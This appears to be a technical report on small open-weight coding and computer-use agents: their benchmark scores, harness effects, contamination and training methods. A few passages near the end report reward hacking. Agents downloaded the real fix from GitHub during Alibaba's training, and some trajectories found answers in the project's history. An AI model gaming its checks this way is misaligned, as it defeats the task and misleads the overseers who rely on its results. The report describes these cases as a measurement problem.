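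Whether a 64,000-token window is enough depends on how much the model writes while it reasons. The trajectories that Together AI collected averaged about 41,000 tokens, and only 1% were longer than about 91,000, so most would have fit. But gpt-oss-20b often overflowed even a 128,000-token window when Mavrin set it to reason at length.

Rounding can also reduce accuracy. Meswani quotes Qwen's own benchmark scores, which are for the unrounded model, so a 4-bit copy on a home computer may do somewhat worse. Inkling 2 Mini mostly avoids this problem because Thinking Machines trained most of its parameters in a 4-bit format from the start. The model takes up about 20 GB, and KIberblick adds that Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, recommends a machine with at least 32 GB of shared memory.

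Quantization doesn't change how much compute it took to train the model, and anyone with the published files can do it.

### Models of similar size with very different scores

In April 2026 Alibaba Cloud published SWE-bench Verified scores for five open models with between 26 and 35 billion parameters, all tested in its own harness. Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B scored 17.4% and the dense Gemma 4 31B scored 52.0%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.5-27B scored 70.0%, 73.4% and 75.0%. A regulator who knows only that a model has about 30 billion parameters therefore can't reliably predict which capability thresholds it will pass.

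Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the weakest model in that table, does nearly as well as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on short programming problems. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of short, self-contained problems, Gemma scored 77.1% and Qwen scored 80.4%. The gap grows from three points to 56 when the models have to navigate a large project and keep working for dozens of steps.

However, some of those 56 points may come from the test setup. Alibaba ran Google's models in a harness it had built, and it had probably trained its own models in a similar one. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it used a public harness called Terminus-2, and the gap between the same two models fell to 17 points (34.2% against 51.5%). Gemma 4 31B even scored slightly higher than Qwen3.5-27B on that benchmark (42.9% against 41.6%), though it trailed by 23 points on SWE-bench Verified. The two benchmarks test different skills, so we can't tell how much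 of the difference comes from ability and how much from setup. Still, Gemma 4 26B-A4B would probably score higher than 17.4% on SWE-bench Verified in a harness that suited it.

Alibaba's figures for its own models also vary. It reported 72.4% for Qwen3.5-27B in February and 75.0% in the April table. The model's parameters were the same, so the difference must come from the test setup or from chance.

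### How much depends on the harness

The most thorough check on a maker's score concerns gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI reported that the model scored 60.7% on SWE-bench, but didn't release the harness or describe the tools the model had used. The official SWE-bench ranking didn't include the 20B model, but it listed the larger gpt-oss-120b at 26%, compared with the 62.4% OpenAI had claimed. An outsider could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI's figures were inflated.

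Mavrin found another explanation in the public logs of the 120B model's run. The model had called a tool named apply_patch 860 times, but the harness had no such tool. The model had learned to edit files this way in training, though the calls looked like hallucinations. To find other tools it had learned to use, Mavrin gave the 20B model hundreds of snippets of reasoning without telling it about any tools, recorded which ones it tried to call, and built a harness that provided them. He also kept messages in the format OpenAI had used in training, because other software converted them into a different one.

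With these changes, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4% at its high reasoning setting and 53.3% at medium. Both scores are close to those OpenAI published (53.2% at medium), which is good evidence that OpenAI reported its results honestly.

Mavrin's results are weaker evidence that the model passes the 60% line. His margin of error at the high setting runs from 56.2% to 64.8%, which includes scores below 60%. He also restarted any attempt that ran out of context until the model gave a final answer, which is a little more generous than allowing a single attempt. If a clear pass is required, the smallest model to reach 60% is Devstral Small 2, at 24B, or Qwen3.5-27B.

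Even Devstral's result depends on the harness. It scored 68.0% in Mistral's own harness and 56.4% in the minimal harness used for the official ranking. The leading models seem to lose less in a shared harness. In February 2026 the SWE-bench team reran the current generation of models with the same harness and instructions, and *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists the results. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%, about four points below the best score any developer had published by then. No small open model made the top ten. The open-weight models that did were all Chinese, and the only one whose size Willison gives, MiniMax M2.5, has 229 billion parameters and scored 75.8%.

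Scores from the SWE-bench team's common harness can make a small model look as capable as a much larger one. Olmedo writes that his 4B model matches gpt-oss-120b, since the two scored 26.8% and 26.0% in that harness. But he had trained his model in the harness, while gpt-oss-120b was calling tools that did not exist. Given what Mavrin found with the 20B model, gpt-oss-120b is almost certainly much better than its 26% score suggests, and the 4B model did not match its ability at a thirtieth of the size.

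For a compute cap, a model's score in a well-matched harness is more relevant than the score a careless user would get in a poorly matched one. Anyone who downloads a model can also download a harness that suits it, and Mavrin has published his.

### Doubts about SWE-bench Verified

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI, which had created SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

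The first is faulty tests. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. That is about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, more than Brand and Denain's estimate of 5 to 10%. If no model could solve any of them legitimately, the highest fair score would be about 84%.

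Faulty tests of this kind matter little at the 20% and 40% lines, because they mostly reject correct work and so understate models' ability. They matter a great deal near the top, where Inkling 2 Mini's 79.2% and Qwen3.8-27B's 77.8% are so close to the ceiling that the benchmark can hardly distinguish these models from stronger ones.

OpenAI's other reason is contamination. The company used a model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and each could reproduce the human-written fix or the wording of the issue for some of them. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible, in at least one case by recalling the release notes of a later version of the software.

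Memorisation is the more serious objection to the trend, since a small model could in principle pass a line by remembering answers, but several things suggest that it is not the main explanation. Small models hold fewer facts, as Thinking Machines notes of its own, so memorised fixes should help large models more. Together AI removed every training task that shared an issue text or a project snapshot with the benchmark, though it could not clean the data that Qwen3-4B had already seen. Chai trained a 905M model from scratch, so he could clean all of its data. He found none of the 500 issue texts or fixes in that data, and the model still solved 34 tasks.

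The 27B models also did well on SWE-bench Pro, a test from the data company Scale AI. It has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI found less contamination there than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. Qwen3.6-27B scored 53.5%, against 50.9% for the 397B model. Qwen3.8-27B, which had barely improved on SWE-bench Verified, scored 61.7%, and Muse Glimmer-30B, a dense model of similar size, scored 51.2%.

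Qwen compares that 61.7% with 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 Max, one of the strongest closed models at the start of 2026. Qwen corrected some faulty tasks and reran the other models on the corrected set, but it copied the officially reported score for Opus. Because the two scores come from different versions of the test, they don't establish that a model that fits on a home graphics card overtook Opus within about six months. If the corrections made a tenth of the tasks solvable and Opus then solved half of those, its score would rise by five points, closing most of the gap. Opus also scores higher on other benchmarks in the same table, including Terminal-Bench 2.1 (78.2% against 73.0%).

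SWE-bench Pro has since had the same problem as its predecessor. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and withdraws the company's earlier recommendation to use it. Some of the flaws inflate scores because the tests check too little to catch incomplete repairs.

The flaws affect every model's score, so they don't explain why small models are much further behind on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reports that the best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Qwen3.8-27B is almost 19 points behind them, even with corrected tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, it is about three points below the best score that OpenAI cited in February 2026.

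## How small computer-use agents became

Small computer-use agents arrived later than small coding agents but then improved faster. In July 2025, the best 7B model in the official OSWorld-Verified ranking scored 28.2%. In April 2026, Holo3-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 3 billion active parameters, scored 80.4%, above the 72.4% students scored on the original tasks. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters have improved too, but by August 2026 none had reached 50% on its own in that ranking.

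### What a desktop agent has to do

A coding agent reads and writes text. When one of its commands fails, the computer usually returns an error message that helps the model fix the command. A computer-use agent mostly gets a picture of the screen and has to work out from it whether its last action succeeded.

The French developer H Company divides computer use into two skills: navigation, which is deciding what to do next, and localization, which is finding the exact coordinates to click. On a 4K screen, a toolbar button 20 pixels square covers only about 1/20,000 of the area. H Company (2026) reports that small elements on such screens are hard to locate, and that its Holo2 model was 10 to 20% more accurate, in relative terms, when it refined its guess over several steps.

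In one OSWorld task, the agent must copy a picture from the desktop to the text cursor's position, on the ninth line of an open document. It can use the program's Insert menu, but if it first clicks elsewhere in the text, it moves the cursor and loses that position. No error message appears, and the next screenshot looks almost the same. To recover, the agent must notice that the cursor moved and remember where it was.

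Small errors add up over a long task. If an agent gets each action right 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it completes a ten-action task about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per action, it completes the task about 90% of the time. Real agents recover from some mistakes, so their completion rates don't follow this formula exactly, but it helps explain how a modest improvement in clicking can raise a score a lot.

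### From 12% to 80%

When Xie and colleagues introduced the OSWorld benchmark in April 2024, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks. General-purpose open-weight models were still doing badly in July 2025, when the benchmark's maintainers ran two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL models, which accept images as well as text, on a repaired version of the tasks. With up to 100 actions per task, the 72B model scored 5.0% and the 32B model 3.9%.

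Models trained specifically for computer use did much better at a tenth of the size. ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 27.4% that month, about the same as the company's earlier UI-TARS-72B (27.1%). OpenCUA-7B scored 28.2%. It comes from Moonshot AI and the University of Hong Kong, whose researchers also maintain the benchmark.

The maintainers ran the first eight models in the table themselves, and those scores come from Yutori's copy of their ranking, dated 7 August 2026. Qwen reported the last four scores itself, on its pages for Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B, which give no step limit for OSWorld. A step is one turn of the agent loop, usually a single click or some typing.

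| Model | Date | Size | Score | Highest line passed | Step limit | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-72B | Jul 2025 | 72B | 27.1% | 25% | 100 | Maintainers |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Jul 2025 | 7B | 27.4% | 25% | 100 | Maintainers |
| OpenCUA-7B | Jul 2025 | 7B | 28.2% | 25% | 50 | Maintainers |
| DeepMiner-Mano-7B | Sep 2025 | 7B | 40.1% | 40% | 100 | Maintainers |
| AutoGLM-OS-9B (can also run code) | Sep 2025 | 9B | 48.0% | 40% | 50 | Maintainers |
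| EvoCUA-8B | Jan 2026 | 8B | 46.1% | 40% | 50 | Maintainers |
| DART-GUI-7B | Jan 2026 | 7B | 40.5% | 40% | 30 | Maintainers |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | Apr 2026 | 35B, 3B active | 80.4% | 72% | 100 | Maintainers |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2026 | 4B | 35.6% | 25% | Not given | Qwen |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2026 | 9B | 41.8% | 40% | Not given | Qwen |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Apr 2026 | 27B | 63.9% | 40% | Not given | Qwen |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Aug 2026 | 27B | 84.3% | 72% | Not given | Qwen |

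With 361 tasks, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about five points. DeepMiner-Mano-7B and DART-GUI-7B exceeded 40% by half a point or less, in one run each, so the true score of either could be slightly below 40%. EvoCUA-8B, from the Chinese company Meituan, exceeded it by more. A cautious reading is that a model of about 8B could do 40% of the tasks by January 2026, or a 9B model by September 2025 if the agent was also allowed to run code.

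Holo3-35B-A3B is the only small model in the official ranking that has passed the 72% line. H Company fine-tuned it from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, using human examples and simulated business software. H Company's *Holo3* (2026) gives a score of 77.8% for this model and 78.85% for a version with more than three times as many parameters (122 billion, 10 billion of them active). The company published only the smaller model's parameters.

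Holo3-35B-A3B had the highest score in the ranking when the maintainers ran it on 20 April. The closest system was an agent built around Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 78.3%. About a month later, an agent built around Claude Opus 4.7 reached 83.6%. The ranking omits some leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Still, Holo3's result suggests that small models can do more than match what larger ones did earlier. It probably scored so well largely because H Company trained it for this kind of work, while its closed rivals are general-purpose models.

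Larger models from the same developer still score higher. DeepMiner-Mano, from the Chinese company Mininglamp, scored 40.1% at 7B and 53.9% at 72B. OpenCUA scored 28.2% at 7B, 34.1% at 32B and 44.9% at 72B, all with 50 steps, although the 72B model came out later and may have had better training. These gains are similar to the 16-point increase between Together AI's 4B and 32B coding models. But Holo3-35B-A3B scored 26 points more than DeepMiner-Mano-72B with half the total parameters, so better training can outweigh a large difference in size.

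### Whether the developers' own scores hold up

Qwen's scores extend the trend. Its 4B model scores 35.6% and is smaller than any model the maintainers have run, and its 27B model has the highest score in the table. Neither model is specialised for computer use.

The Qwen figures also suggest that better clicking is only part of the improvement. On ScreenSpot Pro, a test of finding elements on high-resolution screens, Qwen3.5-4B scored 60.3% and an older 30B-A3B model scored 60.5%. On OSWorld-Verified, the 4B model scored 35.6% and the older model 30.6%. If the two models are about equally good at finding a button, the newer one must be better at something else, such as choosing which button to press.

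Two comparisons give some reason to trust developers' figures. H Company's own score for Holo3-35B-A3B was slightly below the one the maintainers later measured. Qwen lists 73.3% for its larger Qwen3.7-Plus, matching the official ranking, though it may have copied that number. It also lists 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 65.9% for Muse Glimmer-30B. If the 84.3% for Qwen3.8-27B is accurate, a model that runs on one consumer graphics card is within two points of Claude Fable 5, which scored 86.0% in the August ranking.

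However, at least one outsider failed to reproduce a Qwen score. A user of Qwen3.5-9B wrote on Qwen's page for the model that there was "a large gap" between the published 41.8% and their own result, but did not say how large. The user ran the official OSWorld code with screenshots only, a three-second pause after each action and a limit of 15 steps. They adapted an agent program written for the older Qwen3-VL models, and asked Qwen whether it had used the same program and settings.

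Either difference could have affected the score. Mavrin's work on gpt-oss-20b showed how badly a capable coding model can do in a harness that doesn't match its training, and the same may have happened here. The step limit can also lower a score considerably.

The main conclusions about size don't depend on the 9B score. EvoCUA-8B passed the 40% line in a run by the maintainers. The evidence that a 4B model can pass the 25% line was reported by Qwen itself, but Qwen3.5-4B would still pass if its score were ten points lower.

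### How the step limit changes a score

The maintainers have run many models with limits of 15, 50 and 100 steps. An agent that reaches the limit has to stop, even if it is making progress.

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 39.0% | 44.9% | 45.0% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 29.7% | 34.1% | 34.8% |
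| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.5% | 27.3% | 27.4% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 24.3% | 28.2% | 26.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 20 points when the limit rose from 15 steps to 100, and o3's score more than doubled. The two 7B models gained three or four points between 15 and 50 steps, and nothing after that. This is probably because the small models of 2025 either finished quickly or got stuck, while the stronger models could use extra steps to find and correct their mistakes.

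If Qwen allowed 100 steps and Qwen3.5-9B behaves like the older 7B models, the user's 15-step limit would explain only about three points of the gap. If the model behaves more like Claude Sonnet 4.5, the limit could explain most of the gap. Qwen3.5-9B reasons before each reply by default, which may help it use extra steps better than the older models do.

A comparison between models should therefore use the same step limit. DART-GUI-7B's 40.5% with 30 steps is a stronger result than DeepMiner-Mano-7B's 40.1% with 100. A higher limit added at most six points to the scores of the specialised models in the table, which is too little to explain the jump to Holo3.

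### Code, frameworks and chance

Some agents can run code as well as click and type, which can save steps. One script can change every cell in a spreadsheet column, which might otherwise take dozens of clicks. AutoGLM-OS-9B, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, is the smallest such model in the ranking. It scored 46.9% with 15 steps and 48.0% with 50, so the tighter limit hardly affected it. An earlier version that also received a text description of the windows and buttons scored 47.3%, so the high score probably did not depend on that description.

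The ranking records whether an agent has a separate way to run code. Holo3-35B-A3B and EvoCUA-8B have none. An agent without one can still open a terminal on the desktop and type commands, so its score partly measures coding skill. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that agents mostly avoid the graphical interface and spend a lot of computation finding ways to avoid clicking.

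Larger programs built around a model can change its score even more. OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% alone with a limit of 100 steps. In Agent S2.5, a framework from the company Simular, it scored 56.0% with the same limit and no separate way to run code. The entry "Jedi-7B w/ o3" scored 51.0%, but it combines a 7B model with the much larger o3, so it is not a 7B agent. Other entries make several attempts at each task. An agent built on GPT-5 scored 62.6% with one attempt and 69.9% when it could choose the best of ten. None of these systems counts towards the trend in size.

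Scores also vary by chance, and most models in the ranking have had only one run. The maintainers ran Holo3-35B-A3B twice, and the standard deviation of 2.2 points means the two scores differed by three or four points. Both were above 78%, over the 72% line. OpenCUA-7B scored slightly lower with 100 steps than with 50, probably also by chance.

Results that developers produce on their own machines also vary for other reasons. XLANG Lab found that the computer's speed could affect the score. In the task with the text cursor, the setup script presses the down arrow eight times, and if the document hasn't finished loading, the cursor ends up in the wrong place before the agent starts. On the lab's cloud machines, the LibreOffice programs at first took up to a minute to open. The lab also reports that some groups had altered tasks to get higher scores.

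The maintainers' own runs avoid most of these problems, but developers can still train their models on the test, because XLANG Lab publishes the tasks, the starting files and the files that its scripts use to check results. SWE-bench Verified has a similar contamination problem. This doesn't mean that any model in the table was trained on the test, but a high score is more convincing when results from other tests support it.

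Qwen's models also improved outside desktop tasks. From Qwen3.6-27B to Qwen3.8-27B, scores rose from 48.8% to 64.8% on WebArena-Verified, which tests browser use, and from 70.3% to 81.9% on AndroidWorld, which tests the use of phone apps. Both gains are smaller than the 20 points on OSWorld-Verified, but they are too large to come from memorising desktop tasks. H Company built its own set of 486 business tasks and says that Holo3 leads its competitors on the tasks that involve a single application. The hardest tasks involve several applications. In one, the agent reads equipment prices from a PDF, checks them against each employee's remaining budget, and emails every employee an approval or a rejection.

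### Running these agents on a home computer

In June 2026 H Company released smaller models built on the Qwen3.5 family, with 0.8B, 4B and 9B parameters, alongside a new 35B-A3B (*Holo3.1*, 2026). The 4B and 9B models improved from 58% to 72% on AndroidWorld. The 58% matches the scores Qwen reports for the original Qwen3.5 models of those sizes (58.6% and 57.8%), so the extra training seems to have added about 14 points without increasing their size. Qwen reports 62.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same test, although the two companies may have tested differently.

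H Company also reports in the release that a 4-bit copy of Holo3.1-35B-A3B scored about two points lower on OSWorld than the full-precision model. A model that scores 80% would still be well above the human score after a two-point drop. According to H Company's documentation, the 35B model can run on a Mac with 36 GB of memory and an M3 chip or newer.

Speed is a more practical limit. On Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for running AI models, an 8-bit version of the model averaged 6.8 seconds per step. With 4-bit storage and a more efficient harness, that fell to 3.3 seconds, at which a 50-step task would take a little under three minutes. The students in the original study typically took just under two minutes, so a home agent can work at roughly human speed on tasks like these if it doesn't waste many steps.

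*Holo4* (Theillard, 2026) announced the next generation on 28 September, with two open-weight models, 27B and 35B-A3B. H Company says that they can click and type on a screen, write and run code, and call other software directly, often within the same task. The company recommends the 27B model for complex tasks and unfamiliar software because the 35B-A3B model, though larger in total, has far fewer active parameters.

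Holo4 starts to blur the distinction between coding agents and computer-use agents, because it can run a script when that is quicker and use the mouse when a program can't be controlled any other way. OSWorld scores for agents like this will be harder to compare with those of models that only click and type.

### The pace compared with coding

The table shows some of the strongest results for models of roughly 20B to 35B parameters on the two main benchmarks. A given score isn't equally hard to reach on both, so the changes down each column are more informative than the differences across a row.

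| Date | SWE-bench Verified | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Jul–Aug 2025 | gpt-oss-20b: 60.7% | OpenCUA-32B: 34.8% |
| Feb–Mar 2026 | Qwen3.5-27B: 72.4% | GUI-Owl-1.5 32B: 55.4% |
| Apr 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B: 77.2% | Holo3-35B-A3B: 80.4% |
| Aug 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B: 77.8% | Qwen3.8-27B: 84.3% |

Over about a year, the coding score rose by 17 points and the desktop score by almost 50. The coding score rose less partly because coding agents had started earlier and had less room left to improve. SWE-bench Verified may also have stopped measuring real progress. Scores on it barely moved between the last two Qwen releases, but Qwen reports a rise from 13.3% to 42.2% on DeepSWE 1.1, a different coding test. OSWorld-Verified may soon have the same problem, since it has faulty tasks too.

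Coding and computer-use agents have closer scores among the smallest models. One 8B model has scored 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and another 46.1% on OSWorld-Verified. At 4B, the best scores are 43.0% for coding and 35.6% for desktop work, but the coding model was trained specifically for coding, while the desktop model is a general one.

Small coding agents probably do not owe their success only to abundant public code and ready-made tests, because desktop work has far less of either and the model size it requires has also fallen. However, OSWorld tasks are short and use familiar software. Steelman Labs argues that benchmarks of this generation suited the agents because most had static environments and few possible actions. By July 2026, the best model of any size had completed only 20.6% of the longer tasks in OSWorld-V2, a newer test.

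## How agent training makes a small model work

Agent training and better base models (models that have been pre-trained but not post-trained) both helped make small agents work. Each seems to have added roughly 25 to 35 points on SWE-bench Verified between two generations of Qwen models with 3 billion active parameters. The two contributions are now harder to separate because developers also put agent data into pre-training.

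### Imitating recorded attempts

The simplest method has three steps:

1. A capable model attempts thousands of tasks, and the harness records each trajectory.
2. Automatic tests check the results, and the developer usually keeps only the trajectories that passed.
3. A smaller model trains to reproduce the trajectories that remain.

Training on more trajectories helps, but variety matters too. *SWE-smith* (2025) reports that a 32B model scored 28.2% on SWE-bench Verified after training on 500 successful trajectories and 40.2% after training on 5,016. It also reports that trajectories from easy tasks, which the recording model solved repeatedly, made the trained model worse, so the final set has at most three trajectories per task.

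A model can learn bad habits even from trajectories that pass the tests. For *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia removed trajectories in which the agent found the answer in the project's history or on the internet, or kept inspecting the same files.

The third step is supervised fine-tuning. The model reads a trajectory from the start and predicts each token that the recorded agent wrote. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss

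L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum covers the n tokens the agent wrote, and p is the probability that the model gives to the token xₜ after reading everything before it. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. At 0.9 it adds only 0.11. The trajectory also contains text that the computer wrote, such as error messages and the contents of files. The model reads this text but usually doesn't learn to predict it. Singhal and colleagues found that training on it as well gave worse results.

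Successful trajectories for desktop tasks were scarce in 2025 because even the best models failed most of the time. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded people instead. Annotators recruited from crowdsourcing platforms and annotation companies completed 22,625 tasks on their own computers, averaging 18.6 steps each. Software merged the thousands of raw mouse and keyboard events in each recording into a few meaningful actions. It then paired each click with a screenshot from before the mouse began to move, since a later one might show the pointer already on the right button.

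A model trained on about 27,000 of these recordings scored only 4.4% on OSWorld. The recordings showed what people had done but not why, so Wang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write out the reasoning behind each step and look for mistakes. They left the mistaken steps out of training, but the reasoning for the next step explained what had gone wrong, which taught the model to notice and correct errors. With this reasoning added, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 18.5% after training on the same number of recordings.

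### Building tasks that check themselves

Agent training needs many more tasks than SWE-bench has, and they should come from other projects so that the model isn't trained on the test. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes two ways to make such tasks.

One method starts from real pull requests on GitHub. Software splits each request into the buggy code, the fix and the tests. An agent then installs the project in a container, a sealed environment that runs the same way on any machine, and writes a script to check solutions. The script must fail on the buggy code and pass on the fixed code. Some agents wrote scripts that checked only something superficial, so Alibaba began detecting useless checks automatically and trained a dedicated model to build the environments.

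The other way is to add a bug to a working project. A program might change "less than" to "less than or equal to" in one function, or a language model might rewrite the function with a subtle error. Alibaba keeps the bug only if it makes the project's tests fail and undoing the change makes them pass again. A model then writes a bug report, and Alibaba hides the tests that would reveal where the bug is. This produced about 800,000 tasks in more than nine programming languages.

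Smaller collections of tasks can be enough to train a good agent. The Canadian company Cohere trained a 30B-A3B coding model on about 70,000 checkable tasks from some 5,000 projects, according to its *Introducing North Mini Code* (2026).

Desktop tasks are harder to produce in bulk, because no site like GitHub supplies them ready-made and someone has to write a checking script for each one.

### Learning from its own attempts

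In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model practises on these tasks itself. A common form is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-turn RL for GUI Agents*, used it to train DART-GUI-7B. One round goes as follows:

1. The model attempts a task several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
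2. The task's script gives each attempt a reward R, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The training software works out each attempt's advantage A, which measures how much better it did than the group.
4. The software adjusts the parameters so that actions from the better attempts become more likely and actions from the worse ones less likely.

The advantage is

A = (R − R̄) / σ

where R̄ is the mean reward in the group and σ its standard deviation. The adjustment in the last step raises the objective

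J = average of [ min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂) × A) − β × D ]

Here ρ is the probability of an action under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. "Clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε₁ and 1 + ε₂. D measures how far the model has drifted from a fixed reference copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that drift.

Cohere uses groups of eight attempts with pass-or-fail rewards. Its objective differs from GRPO, but the same group size can illustrate how GRPO works. If two of the eight attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.43. Each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73, and each failing attempt has −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.58.

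Suppose the agent opened a particular file in one of the passing attempts, and the model had given that action a probability of 10%. When the update begins, ρ is 1 and the slope of ρA is A times the slope of the action's log-probability, which is the basic policy-gradient rule. Because A is positive, the update makes opening that file more likely. If ε₂ is 0.2, raising the probability above 12% no longer increases the objective, which limits how much one lucky group can change the model.

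Li and colleagues calculate the mean and standard deviation over all the steps in the group, not over attempts, so longer attempts count for more. The figures above hold when all the attempts have the same number of steps.

Every action in a passing attempt gets the same credit, including the pointless ones. Over many groups of attempts, useful actions appear more often in successes, so the credit for pointless ones tends to cancel out. Li and colleagues also speed up learning by training only on the 80% of steps where the model was least certain.

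If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. If every task were equally hard, a model that solves 4% of them would have at least one success in only 28% of groups of eight, compared with 92% for a model that solves 26.8%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so a weak model learns only from a few easy ones. Developers therefore usually fine-tune a small model on trajectories before they start reinforcement learning.

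Cohere prepared its model for this stage with fine-tuning, after which the model could solve 80.2% of SWE-bench Verified at least once in ten attempts. Most tasks of that difficulty would therefore give it some successes to learn from. When every attempt at a task failed, Li and colleagues' software added a successful trajectory collected earlier. Their model's success rate rose to 46% on 22 tasks that it could never solve at first.

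Practice is slow on a desktop because one attempt can take tens of minutes. Li and colleagues ran hundreds of desktops at once, each starting a new attempt as soon as it finished the last, while another part of the system updated the model. This kept the desktops busy 68% of the time, up from 12%, and training ran nearly twice as fast. Earlier reinforcement learning efforts on OSWorld had added only two to four points.

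A model can also learn to pass the check without doing the work. During Alibaba's training, agents reconnected their copy of a project to GitHub and downloaded the real fix, even though Alibaba had removed the links and the later history. Alibaba then blocked any command that contained both the project's web address and a download tool. With the block in place, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose and the average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130, so the model was apparently learning to work for longer.

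### Adding agent data to pre-training

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pre-training and post-training. It uses the same method as pre-training, but on text closer to an agent's work. Singhal and colleagues' mix included 41% pull requests with their discussions, 20% whole code projects and 10% agent trajectories. Another 20% repeated ordinary pre-training text so that the model would keep its general abilities. Documents could be up to 256,000 tokens long, compared with 8,000 in Nvidia's pre-training, a limit too short for most projects.

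Singhal and colleagues measured the effect of mid-training by varying it across versions of a 30B-A3B model, then giving each version identical fine-tuning. The version with no mid-training scored 59.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Mid-training on 100 billion tokens raised that to 60.5% without the trajectories and 63.5% with them, so the trajectories accounted for most of the gain despite being only a tenth of the text. With five times as much mid-training, a slightly different version of the model rose from 60.7% to 64.5% on the same benchmark, and from 55.8% to 62.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages.

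Other kinds of mid-training have had effects of about the same size. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) trained models to write functions missing from the middle of existing code. With the same post-training, this raised a 7B model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 2.8 points and a 14B model's by 3.0.

The model in *Kimi-Dev* (2025) first learned separate repair skills, then trained on the same trajectories as the 32B model in SWE-smith. It scored 48.6%, eight points more than that model, but some of the difference probably comes from its larger size (72 billion parameters) rather than its training.

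### What training added to the same starting model

The clearest evidence that agent training helps comes from models tested before and after it, because their size and earlier training are the same in both tests.

| Starting model | After agent training | Test | Before | After | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | mini-coder 4B | SWE-bench Verified | 4.0% | 26.8% | Imitation |
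| Kimi-VL-A3B | OpenCUA-A3B | OSWorld-Verified | 10.3% | 19.9% | Imitation |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | OpenCUA-32B | OSWorld-Verified | 3.9% | 34.8% | Imitation |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | DART-GUI-7B | OSWorld-Verified | 27.5% | 42.1% | Reinforcement learning |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Holo3-35B-A3B | OSWorld-Verified | 54.5% | 77.8% | Mixed |

Olmedo trained mini-coder on 400,000 trajectories, totaling about 5.5 billion tokens. In Olmedo's results with 100 attempts per task, the starting model solved 25.1% of the tasks at least once, and the trained model solved 60.2%. These results suggest that the starting model's low score wasn't only due to not knowing how to use the harness. The training seems to have brought new tasks within reach, as well as making the model more reliable on those it could already solve sometimes.

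Agent training can outweigh a large difference in size. Wang and colleagues' 7B model scored 28.2% on OSWorld-Verified, while Alibaba's general-purpose 72B model from the same family scored 5.0%. If Alibaba trained both sizes on the same amount of data, the larger one took about ten times the compute. Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators leave a tenfold margin for improvements made after pre-training, but that margin would have been too small for desktop work in 2025.

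On a test of single steps, the trained 7B model got 75.2% right and the untrained 72B model 67.0%, far less than a tenfold difference. The test came from the same group's recordings, which gave the 7B model an advantage. Even so, small gains per step add up over a whole task.

OpenCUA's training improved more than a model's ability to find the right element on a screen. On some tests of that ability, Qwen2.5-VL-32B without the training did as well as or better than an OpenCUA model based on the older Qwen2-VL-7B. But on full OSWorld tasks, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 3.9% and the OpenCUA model scored 23.0%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to planning and reflecting on mistakes.

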